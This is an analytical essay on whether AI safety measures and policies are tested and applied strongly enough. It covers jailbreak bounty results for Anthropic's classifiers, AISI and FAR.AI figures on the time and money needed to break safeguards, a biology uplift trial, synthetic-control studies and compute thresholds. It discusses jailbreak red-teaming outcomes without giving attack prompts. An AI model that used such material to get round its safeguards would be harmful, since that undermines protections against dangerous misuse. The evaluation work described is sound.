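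Estimating how many paths are left is harder. Böhme used a formula based on the numbers of paths seen once and seen twice. At 12 hours it gives about 1,430 missing paths, roughly three times the 450 or so that the fuzzer found in the rest of the week. At 24 hours it gives 107, but the fuzzer went on to find about 300, nearly three times as many. A safety team should therefore trust these methods more for deciding on the next batch of testing than for announcing that testing is almost done.

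### When attempts are not independent

The 3/n limit and the Good-Turing estimate both assume that each attempt is an independent draw from the same pool. But red-teamers learn from each failure, copy one another and try variations on whatever nearly worked. If a team makes 1,000 attempts that are all versions of one idea, it may learn little more than it would from ten, and a limit of 3 in 1,000 would be far too optimistic.

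Böhme's fuzzer had the same problem, because it chose new inputs by modifying old ones that had reached new code. After ten minutes it had covered 70.5 per cent of the library's code. The statistical forecast for five minutes later was 71.7 per cent, but the actual figure was 83.3 per cent. Böhme found that such errors shrank as the number of inputs grew, but a red team rarely makes a hundred million attempts.

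One attempt can also reveal several flaws. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) distinguishes the chance that the next test covers anything new from the expected number of new things it covers, which can be higher. If a single attempt exposed five flaws, all five would count as seen once, and the director's case for more testing would look stronger than it was.

The most serious limitation is that these methods apply only to the attempts a particular team could have made. Böhme notes that his estimates cover only the inputs his fuzzer could generate. Likewise, if novices find nothing in 10,000 attempts, they have shown that their attempts rarely succeed, but nobody can calculate from their results what an expert would find.

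### Three thousand hours without a universal jailbreak

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures on testing effort. It protects some models with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations and block dangerous content. Its testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the great majority of dangerous questions in a field.

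Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a private programme that offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took part actively, and in more than 3,000 hours none of them found a universal jailbreak. The amount of testing is uncertain even here, because Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs and testers' reports. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and they warn that the self-reports may have inflated it.

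In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack an updated version of its classifiers for a week. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's web post about the results, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

The private test had not ruled this out. If each hour counts as one attempt, 3,000 hours without a success exclude only rates above one success per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 3,700 hours would produce between three and four successes on average. If a system yields one universal jailbreak every 3,700 hours on average, a 3,000-hour test would find none 44 per cent of the time.

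The comparison doesn't show that extra hours made the difference either, because the public attacked a different version, with eight questions instead of ten. Public testers also got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, while most of the private testers got feedback once and then a single retry.

The timing of the successes is more informative, because nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days and four people did on the sixth and seventh. If successes had come at a constant rate, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would have been (2/7)^4, or less than 1 per cent. The participants were probably improving with practice, although Anthropic also announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have increased effort. If practice matters this much, 300 people working ten hours each are a weaker test than 30 people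 working a hundred hours each, even though the total hours are the same.

The results also depend on what counts as a failure. Of the four people who answered everything, Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak, another was a borderline case, and two did not meet its criteria. The software developer Willison (2025) was disappointed that the private programme aimed only at universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Several jailbreaks did work on some questions, and nine of the 113 reports gave substantive answers to more than six of the ten when an answer needed half the detail an unprotected model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five.

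One report did seem to contain answers to all ten questions, but it relied on a fault in how engineers had installed the classifiers, so it did not count against the classifiers. Excluding it is fair if the aim is to judge the classifiers, but a real attacker would not care which part had failed.

Anthropic later tested other versions, and the results for one show that the same testers can miss jailbreaks even when they spend more hours looking. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that paid volunteers made 569,000 attempts on this version without finding a jailbreak that answered every question in nearly full detail. By the 3/n rule, the upper limit on the success rate would be about one in 190,000 attempts. Yet experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. A critic who called the first test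 too weak would have been right, but more because of who did the testing than how much they did.

### Hours and dollars needed to break a safeguard

Nearly every safeguard fails eventually, so a team can learn more by recording how long a safeguard took to break than whether it broke. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, records how long its own experts take. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that they found vulnerabilities in every system they tested. But for requests about biological misuse, they needed about 40 times as long to break one model as to break another that the same developer had released six months earlier. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

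When safeguards improve, the same amount of testing is less likely to find a jailbreak. If a jailbreak takes 10 minutes on average and success is equally likely at every moment, a one-hour test finds one 99.8 per cent of the time. If it takes seven hours on average, the same test finds one only 13 per cent of the time, and testers would need 21 hours to reach 95 per cent. A company that kept its testing budget constant over those six months could easily have gone from failing its test to passing it, and might have concluded that its model could no longer be jailbroken.

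The 40-fold figure compares only two models, so it is weak evidence about safeguards in general. In the same talk, Davies said a single model resisted for about five hours when the team asked about biological misuse but only about ten minutes in other harmful categories. This comparison is useful because the company and underlying model are the same. Davies attributes such improvements to effort and investment, since a model's general capability hardly predicts how well it resists attack. That supports the view that more work on safeguards makes them more effective. However, answers on some subjects may be harder to extract, and nobody has published how much each company spent on each category.

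The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to break them reliably. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. For two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. More companies should report null results with a dollar figure, so that readers can see how strong the test was. Anyone who thinks it was too weak can propose a larger budget, which FAR.AI could then use in another test.

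### Experiments that vary the defence

Developers can vary the amount of protection as well as the amount of testing. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes, using the same training data and settings. They also varied the amount of training data and the number of ways they reworded or disguised the examples. They measured the share of attacks each classifier caught at a fixed level of false alarms, because any classifier can catch more attacks by refusing more harmless requests. The prototype in the private programme refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product.

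Classifiers caught more attacks with each increase in size. More training data also helped substantially, and more rewording generally helped. These are some of the best dose-response curves in AI safety, because the researchers set the dose themselves and changed one thing at a time. Their main weakness is that the attacks came from a fixed collection, while real attackers change their approach once a defence improves.

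Cunningham and colleagues trained a different detector, a probe, on about a quarter of their data and found that more examples did not improve it. A probe is a classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity and needs very little compute. Combining different kinds of detectors did help. Two ordinary classifiers together were only modestly better than one, but a probe and an ordinary classifier together were much better, apparently because they made different mistakes. A developer who doubled the probe's training data might have concluded that probes had reached their limit.

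Cunningham and colleagues also compared four complete systems. They counted a serious flaw whenever a tester found an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
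| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cheap screen, then a stronger classifier | 28 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The later designs did as well or better with a small fraction of the computing. If the researchers had stopped after two systems, they might have concluded that 50 per cent more computing halves the number of flaws. The amount of computing a company uses for its safeguards is therefore a poor measure of how well they work, unless the design stays the same.

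Testers found 13 flaws in the older system and one in the newest, but they attacked the newest far less, so these counts don't show that it is 13 times as safe. Per attempt, they found flaws in the older system a little under four times as often, and even that difference is uncertain. At the older system's rate, the 198,000 attempts on the newest would produce about 3.7 serious flaws on average, but one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The protected models, the questions and the payments to testers also changed between tests. Together, the four results suggest real progress but don't measure it precisely.

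### When a reassuring test may have been too weak

When a study finds that a model is not dangerous, people who worry about AI can also use the insufficient-dose defence, by replying that the participants had too little time, skill or help. That would have been true of Anthropic's paid volunteers.

The best test case is a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory biology. Governments and AI companies fear that models could help someone without training make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, where they worked without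 instruction on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, and everyone had received four hours of training in using AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was success in all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) succeeded. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI making success about a quarter as likely or more than two and a half times as likely.

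Before the results were known, experts and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. Both rates were much too high. The predicted gain of 15 percentage points also looks wrong, since a rough interval for the difference runs from 10 points lower to 7 points higher. But the forecasters also expected AI to multiply the chance of success by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval for that ratio. Which measure matters depends on how many attempts are likely. A government concerned about a few hundred would-be attackers needs to know how many more of them would succeed, and doubling a very small chance would add few successes, though it could add many over thousands of attempts.

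So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With the same statistical test and the same success rate in the internet group, the researchers would have needed more than 300 people in each group to raise this chance to 80 per cent. Extra participants would have made the result more precise but would not have given anyone more help from AI. Critics who call the trial too small should therefore specify whether they mean too few participants or too little help from AI.

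AI may have helped with parts of the work. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, the rate was 68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate in 21 of them. They also combined all the tasks in a model and estimated that AI makes success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These results suggest a modest benefit, but the model deserves less weight because the researchers chose it after seeing that the main analysis had failed.

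In the trial, AI use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process), and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. People who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship. This evidence is weak because nobody assigned participants to heavy or light use, and people who were stuck may have asked for more help. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a substantial benefit remains possible.

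Hong and colleagues acknowledge that more skilled users might have gained more and that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. In a commentary for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one co-author of the study adds that trials like this one measure a combination of what a model can do and how well people use it, and that many participants may have been slow to learn. But the co-author also argues that the result lowered the estimated risk from mid-2025 models, because it surprised most experts, and that nobody yet knows whether such trials understate or overstate real-world danger.

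Other studies have found larger effects, but on different outcomes. AISI reports that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes unpublished AISI studies in which novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. Five people in the trial completed the core tasks without AI, so such successes don't show how much the AI contributed unless there is a comparison group.

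The models the trial tested are also more than a year old now, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who run such trials and found that changes in models, user skill and what counts as ordinary internet access make the results hard to interpret. A critic can therefore fairly say that the 2025 result does not cover a 2026 model. That is a reason to repeat the trial, and the METR commentary suggests doing so about twice a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was fixed costs, so adding another model would be cheap.

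Researchers would learn even more by randomly giving some participants four hours of training in AI use and others forty, and asking critics beforehand how large a difference they expect. If the people with forty hours did no better, it would be much harder to blame the 2025 result on poor training. If they did far better, the critics would have been right, and governments would know that a short trial with beginners can miss a real danger.

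## Comparison groups and synthetic controls when one place acts

A company can decide at random which products get more testing, but a government that passes a law usually applies it to everyone in its territory on the same day. Researchers then have no untreated group inside the territory, so they look for one outside it.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose one state passes a law that makes companies test AI systems before hospitals and banks can use them, and three other states do nothing. The table shows serious AI incidents per million users.

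| | Year 3, before the law | Year 5, after the law |
|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 22 | 24 |
| Average of the other three | 26 | 32 |

A critic who looked only at the top row would see incidents rise after the law and might call it a failure. But they rose by more elsewhere. The difference-in-differences method subtracts one change from the other:

(24 − 22) − (32 − 26) = −4

The baseline here is 22 + 6 = 28, so the law appears to have prevented 4 incidents per million users. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the law the state's rate would have changed by the same amount as the others'. It doesn't require the states to start at the same level.

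Nobody can check this assumption for the years after the law, but researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before it. Suppose that from year 1 to year 3 the rate rose by 4 a year in the state that later passed the law, and by an average of 3 a year in the others. If the state's rate had kept rising by 4 a year without the law, it would have reached 30 in year 5, so the law would have prevented 6 incidents instead of 4. The estimate also depends on whether researchers assume parallel trends in numbers or in percentages. The other states' rate rose by 23 per cent. The same percentage rise from 22 would have taken the state to about 27, so the law would have prevented about 3 incidents.

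### Building a synthetic control

Some of the other states may resemble the treated one much more than the rest do, and a plain average ignores this. A synthetic control is an average of untreated places, weighted to match the treated place's past. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) explains how to build one.

Researchers first choose the donors, which are places that have not adopted a similar measure. They then look for the weights that solve this problem:

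minimise √[(X₁ − X₀W)′ V (X₁ − X₀W)], with every weight at least 0 and all the weights adding up to 1

X₁ lists the treated place's characteristics before the measure, usually including past values of the outcome. X₀ holds the same list for each donor, and W holds the donors' weights, so X₀W describes the synthetic place. The formula measures the distance between the two places, and V sets how much each characteristic counts. Abadie and colleagues chose V so that the synthetic place's outcome followed the real one as closely as possible before the measure began. Because the weights can't be negative and add up to 1, the synthetic place stays within the range of the donors.

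In the example, the incident rates in years 1 to 3 are the only characteristics.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Donor B | 20 | 27 | 34 | 41 | 48 |
| Donor C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| State with the law | 14 | 18 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
| Synthetic state (0.6 A + 0.4 B) | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 | 30 |

Weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 match the state's past exactly. In year 1, for instance, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14. Donor C gets no weight because its rate was flat while the treated state's was climbing. The estimated effect is the gap after the law starts, which is 3 incidents per million users in year 4 and 6 in year 5. The plain average gave an estimate of 4 for year 5 because it included donor C.

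To find out whether a gap of 6 is unusual, researchers run placebo tests. They pretend that each donor in turn passed the law, build a synthetic version of that donor from the other places, and measure the gap. If places with no law show gaps just as large, the real gap is weak evidence that the law had an effect. The test doesn't work in this example. Donor A had the lowest rate in every year, donor B the highest in year 3 and donor C the highest in year 1, so no weighted average of the other states can match any of them. Even with perfect matches, the state with the law would have the largest of the four gaps a quarter of the time by chance. Researchers need at least 19 donors to reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

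Researchers can choose the weights without seeing any outcomes from after the law, so they can publish them before the results are known. This is a major advantage in arguments about dose, because neither the law's defenders nor its critics can then adjust the baseline to suit themselves.

### California's tobacco programme

The standard real case is Proposition 99, which California's voters approved in November 1988. It added 25 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes, and the state spent the money on health and on campaigns against smoking. The programme also encouraged towns to pass their own restrictions. No Californian town required restaurants to be completely smoke-free before the programme, and about 140 introduced that requirement between 1989 and 2000.

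Abadie and colleagues had cigarette sales for every state from 1970, 19 years before California's programme began. They removed states that later started large tobacco programmes or raised cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more, leaving 38 donor states. Utah got a third of the weight, and Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut shared the rest. In 1988, sales per person were 90 packs in California, 92 in synthetic California, and 114 in the average donor state.

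After 1988, cigarette sales fell much faster in the real California than in the synthetic one. By 2000 they were about 26 packs per person lower than they would have been without the programme, and the average reduction over the period from 1989 was about a quarter.

Abadie and colleagues then ran the placebo test on all 38 donors. Some matched badly, above all New Hampshire, which had the highest sales of any donor in every year before the programme. A state that matched badly before the programme will show a large gap afterwards too, so they compared each state's average squared gap after 1988 with its average before. California's average was about 130 times as large after 1988, and no donor had so high a ratio. The chance of picking the state with the highest ratio at random from the 39 would have been 1/39, or 2.6 per cent.

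This is strong evidence that something unusual happened in California after 1988, and slightly weaker evidence that the programme caused it, because California wasn't assigned the programme at random. Californians voted for it, and a growing dislike of smoking could have led to both the vote and part of the fall in sales. The estimate also combines the effects of the tax, the advertising and the local laws, so it can't show which of them to expand.

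### Why a larger dose is a harder question

A synthetic control estimates what would have happened without a measure, so it can show only the effect of the amount that the place applied. California's result shows that a 25-cent cigarette tax, together with its campaigns and local laws, reduced smoking, but not what a 50-cent tax would have done.

California later reduced its dose. In 1991 the state diverted much of the programme's money to medical services, and in 1992 the governor halted the media campaign, which resumed at the end of the year with a smaller budget. Abadie and colleagues cite an earlier study by Fichtenberg and Glantz, which estimated that the programme sped up the fall in sales by 2.72 packs per person a year from 1989 to 1992, but by only 0.67 from 1993 to 1997. This looks like a dose-response curve, and a supporter could fairly cite it when asking the state to restore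 the funding.

But Fichtenberg and Glantz compared California with the rest of the United States, where Massachusetts started a similar programme in 1993 and Arizona and Oregon followed. Once other states act, California's lead grows more slowly even if its own programme works as well as before. Abadie and colleagues left those states out and estimated a reduction of 24 packs by 1997, compared with 14 in the earlier study. That is an average of 2.7 packs a year over nine years, so much of the apparent slowdown may have come from the comparison group. The smokers who found it easiest to quit may also have quit first, which would slow the decline regardless of the budget.

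Researchers might instead compare places that applied different amounts of the same measure. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) proves that this requires a stronger assumption than parallel trends. Suppose one state hires 20 AI inspectors and another hires 100. Compared with states that hired none, incidents per million users fall by 4 in the first state and by 10 in the second. Parallel trends are enough to justify each estimate. But the difference of 6 is the effect of hiring 80 more inspectors only if 20 inspectors would also have prevented 4 incidents per million users in the second state.

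Perhaps they would have done much better there, because most of its incidents happen in a few large hospitals that are easy to inspect. If 20 inspectors would have prevented 9 incidents, the difference between the states splits into two parts:

10 − 4 = (10 − 9) + (9 − 4)

The first part, 1, is the true effect of the extra 80 inspectors in the state that hired them. The second part, 5, is what Callaway and colleagues call selection bias. It arises because the two states respond differently to the same dose. We can't tell its size from the data, because nobody observed the second state with 20 inspectors.

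Selection can also hide the benefit of a larger dose. Suppose one state hires 100 inspectors because its problems are difficult, and another hires 20. In the first state, the 100 inspectors prevent 4 incidents, and 20 would have prevented none. The extra 80 were therefore needed, but if both states end up with the same number of incidents, critics would say they were wasted.

Callaway and colleagues call the assumption that rules this out "strong" parallel trends. It requires that, for each dose, the places that chose it changed by the same amount, on average, as all the places would have if they had received it. That is hard to believe when governments choose their doses with some idea of what will work for them. Even if every government chose its best dose and would gain nothing from a little more, places with higher doses could still show larger effects. Checking trends from before the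 measure doesn't help, because no place had received any dose then.

Economists usually analyse such data with a regression that gives one number for the effect of each extra unit of dose. Callaway and colleagues show that this number typically depends most on doses near the average and least on very low and very high ones. The number can therefore be misleading if the measure does nothing below a certain dose, which is when the insufficient-dose defence is right.

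Researchers can make the comparison more credible by using only places with similar doses, if they assume that such places respond alike. But then they learn only about the effects of small increases in dose. A natural experiment would be better, such as one where a funding formula or a sharp legal cut-off sets the dose.

### A petition website and a blocked chatbot

In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts petitions with AI. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used this delay for a difference-in-differences analysis, then confirmed the results with a synthetic control that added New Zealand and India. The same design would also suit a study of a safety measure.

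With the tool, the median petition became 54 words longer, an increase of about half, and its vocabulary became more complex. Independent raters judged that petitions were better written and more persuasive after the tool arrived. But the share of petitions that received at least one comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points (95 per cent interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3).

Corpus and colleagues measured use of the tool as well as petition outcomes, which makes their null result much more useful. They estimate that the tool wrote more than half of the petitions in the countries that had it, so the result can't be explained by hardly anyone trying it. If the benefit grows in proportion to use, a tool that wrote every petition would raise the share with a comment by less than 2.7 percentage points, twice the top of the interval. The tool changed the text of petitions but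 did not improve their outcomes, which Suchman would have called a failure of theory. Corpus and colleagues suggest that people may put less effort into promoting a petition they did not write, in which case wider use of the tool would make outcomes worse.

Researchers have also studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which the country's data protection authority imposed for four weeks in April 2023 because of privacy concerns. They mainly studied how the ban affected software developers' work, which they measured through GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Any effect on that work was at most a side effect of a measure meant to protect personal data, but the ban is a good example of a delivered dose that was smaller than the announced one.

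*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported within weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban that Italian developers released about 50 per cent fewer pieces of software on the first two working days and then recovered. The paper is now mainly useful as a warning about early results. Even in that version, three broader measures of activity showed no clear drop. The revised paper that replaced it, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), covers more than 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain and finds no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of their work. Developers with newer accounts produced slightly more without ChatGPT.

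Many Italians got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a synthetic Italy built from other EU countries. They found that Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day after the ban began. Use of hard-to-block connections to Tor, a network that hides where users are, rose by about 9 per cent over the week. Developers could also legally switch to other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard.

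Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months and found that the ban reduced productivity by 6.4 per cent. They explain how workarounds dilute such an estimate. If those who get round the ban lose nothing, then:

measured effect = effect of losing access × share of people who lost it

If a fifth of the developers kept using ChatGPT, a measured loss of 6.4 per cent means a loss of 8 per cent for the rest. If half did, the loss for the rest is 12.8 per cent. Nobody knows the share, because the figures on searches and Tor cover all internet users, not just developers. The formula also leaves out the time people spend getting round a ban, which can reduce their output even if they succeed.

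Bonabi and colleagues argue that Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall effect because they looked at only four working days after the ban. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bonabi and colleagues' own estimate of the loss was 8.7 per cent when they restricted their analysis to the first week, larger than over the full period. So the two teams disagree about nearly the same days. They also disagree about beginners, who Bonabi and colleagues say gained the most productivity from ChatGPT. The teams used different comparison countries and measured output differently, and it isn't clear which of these choices matters more.

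Researchers could test whether workarounds hid a larger effect. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations forbid virtual private networks and Tor on their equipment. If workarounds explain the small effect, developers at those organisations should have lost more than developers who work at home on their own computers. Employers choose their own rules, so this comparison would have the selection problem that Callaway and colleagues describe, but the result could still count against the explanation.

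### Few developers and models sold everywhere

All these methods need places that the measure did not affect, and for frontier AI (the most capable models) there may be none. A developer that changes its model to satisfy one country's law may well sell the changed model everywhere, because keeping two versions is expensive. A comparison of countries would then miss most of the law's benefit, just as a comparison of labs does when one lab fixes flaws that another has published. Critics would call the law useless and its defenders might call it too weak, even though it had worked well at home and abroad. Abadie and colleagues point out a similar problem on a smaller scale with tobacco: their estimate is too low if hostility to smoking spread from California to other states.

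Researchers could compare developers instead of countries, but there are very few of them. If one of six leading developers adopts a safeguard and the other five serve as donors, a placebo test cannot give a probability below one in six, however large the gap. The largest developer may also resemble New Hampshire, with so many more users and incidents than the others that no weighted average of them can match it.

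Rare harms make a gap hard to see even when there are enough donors. Take a state and two donors that each average 20 serious incidents a year, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If incidents occur independently, chance alone typically moves the gap by about 5.5 in either direction:

√(20 + 0.6² × 20 + 0.4² × 20) ≈ 5.5

The law would have to prevent about 11 of the 20 incidents for its effect to stand out in a single year.

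A match based on a short history is less reliable. Abadie and colleagues show that a close fit before the measure is reassuring only when the period is long relative to the size of random fluctuations. They had 19 years of data. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a researcher studying a chatbot law that took effect in January 2026 has three full years of data from before the law. With 38 donors and three numbers to match, many different sets of weights will often fit perfectly, and they may give quite different baselines for the next year. Monthly data would provide 36 numbers, but a state with 20 incidents a year has fewer than two a month, so the weights would mostly match noise. New models also come out every few months, and a combination of states that matched the treated state when people used last year's models may not match it when they use this year's.

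The methods should work better for rules about how people use AI in a particular place, such as a state's requirements for AI in hospitals or schools, because a hospital can change its procedures without changing the model that everyone else uses. Developers could help by introducing a new safeguard in some countries a few weeks before others, as Change.org did with its writing tool. Users in the later countries would go without the protection for those weeks, so a staggered release is easier to justify when nobody yet knows whether the safeguard works. To learn about dose as well, a developer could release a weaker and a stronger version at the same time and randomly assign them to countries.

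## Compute thresholds and chip export controls

Several AI laws set thresholds in training compute, which lets researchers compare models just above a threshold with models just below it. This comparison works even when a developer sells the same model everywhere, which spoils comparisons between countries. The United States has also restricted compute directly by limiting exports of AI chips to China. It tightened those limits in 2022, 2023 and 2024 and has since relaxed some of them, so they offer more changes in strictness to study than any other AI policy.

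### The thresholds in December 2026

| Law | Line (operations) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, September 2025 | 10^26 | Enacted |
| New York, December 2025 | 10^26 | Enacted |
| Illinois, July 2026 | 10^26 | Starts January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |

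The American order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found no known model above that threshold at the end of 2024, three weeks before President Trump revoked the order. As far as outsiders could tell, no finished model crossed the threshold while the order was in force, so the order's record can't show whether compute thresholds work.

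The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, track serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

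The three state laws are similar enough that Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them essentially a national framework. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that New York's law covers only models with more than $100 million in compute costs, which Crowell & Moring's comparison doesn't mention. The framework may not last, because Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a plan in Congress to override such laws.

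### The line and the duties

People who call these laws too weak may want a lower compute threshold or heavier duties. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* treats the two separately, using revenue to decide which companies above the compute threshold have heavier duties. A company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations but has annual revenue of $500 million or less must publish a short report giving details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A company with more revenue must also write and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and pay for an independent audit every year.

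If Illinois lowered its compute threshold to 10^25, some of the newly covered developers would owe only the short report. Lowering the revenue threshold to $100 million would cover no new models but might require more audits. A third way to increase regulation would be to raise the fines. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million.

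AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends light duties, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow, so governments should start with transparency. Someone could accept this argument against heavier duties and still want a lower compute threshold.

### Bunching below the line

If developers dislike the duties, some will train slightly smaller models to escape them. A bunching study looks for this by comparing the number of models just below the threshold with the number expected there without the law. Economists use the same method to find people who report incomes just below the point where a higher tax rate starts.

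Suppose a law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Researchers sort models from several years into narrow ranges of training compute. They then fit a smooth curve to the model counts in ranges further from the threshold to estimate how many models would be in the ranges near it without the law.

| Training compute (10^25 operations) | Models expected without the law | Actual models |
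|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 6.3 | 12 | 12 |
| 6.3 to 7.9 | 11 | 11 |
| 7.9 to 10 | 10 | 16 |
| 10 to 12.6 | 9 | 3 |
| 12.6 to 15.8 | 8 | 8 |
| 15.8 to 20 | 7 | 7 |

Researchers expected nine models just above the compute threshold but found three. They also found six more models than expected just below it, so developers apparently shrank two thirds of the models that would have fallen just above. Chance alone would produce three or fewer models above the threshold about 2 per cent of the time.

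This would show that developers took the law seriously enough to avoid it, but not that it made any model safer. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's warning that a threshold rewards developers for getting under it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". A lack of bunching would be just as hard to interpret. Developers might accept the duties because they already do the work, or because the duties are too light to be worth avoiding, in which case critics who call the law too weak would be right.

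The example needs 57 models within a factor of four of each other in training compute, far more than the real data contain. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that only two publicly available models were above 10^26 in April 2025, and about 30 were above 10^25. With a third as many models as in the example, researchers would expect three just above the threshold. If they found only one, they would have little reason to suspect avoidance, because chance produces one or none about a fifth of the time.

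Many developers also keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. An estimate that could be off by a factor of two either way might put a model in any of about six ranges in the table. The six extra models would then be spread across the table at about one per range, and nobody would notice them.

### Comparing models on either side

A discontinuity design compares how developers treat models just above a law's compute threshold with how they treat models just below it. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations should be about as dangerous as one trained with 0.9 × 10^26, so if developers test the first much more thoroughly, the law is probably the reason. Suppose outside experts evaluated eight of the ten models just above the threshold and five of the ten just below. The law would appear to have raised the evaluation rate by 30 percentage points, but with so few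 models the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 70.

Bunching can also ruin this comparison. Suppose 20 models are close to the line, half from careful developers who always hire outside experts to evaluate their models and half from careless ones who never do. Without the law, each side would have five models of each kind. If the law changes nobody's testing but four careless developers each shrink a model to get under the line, five of the six models above it have outside evaluations (83 per cent), compared with five of the 14 below it (36 per cent). Researchers would credit the law with a gain of 48 points, but the whole gap would come from careless developers moving their models below the line.

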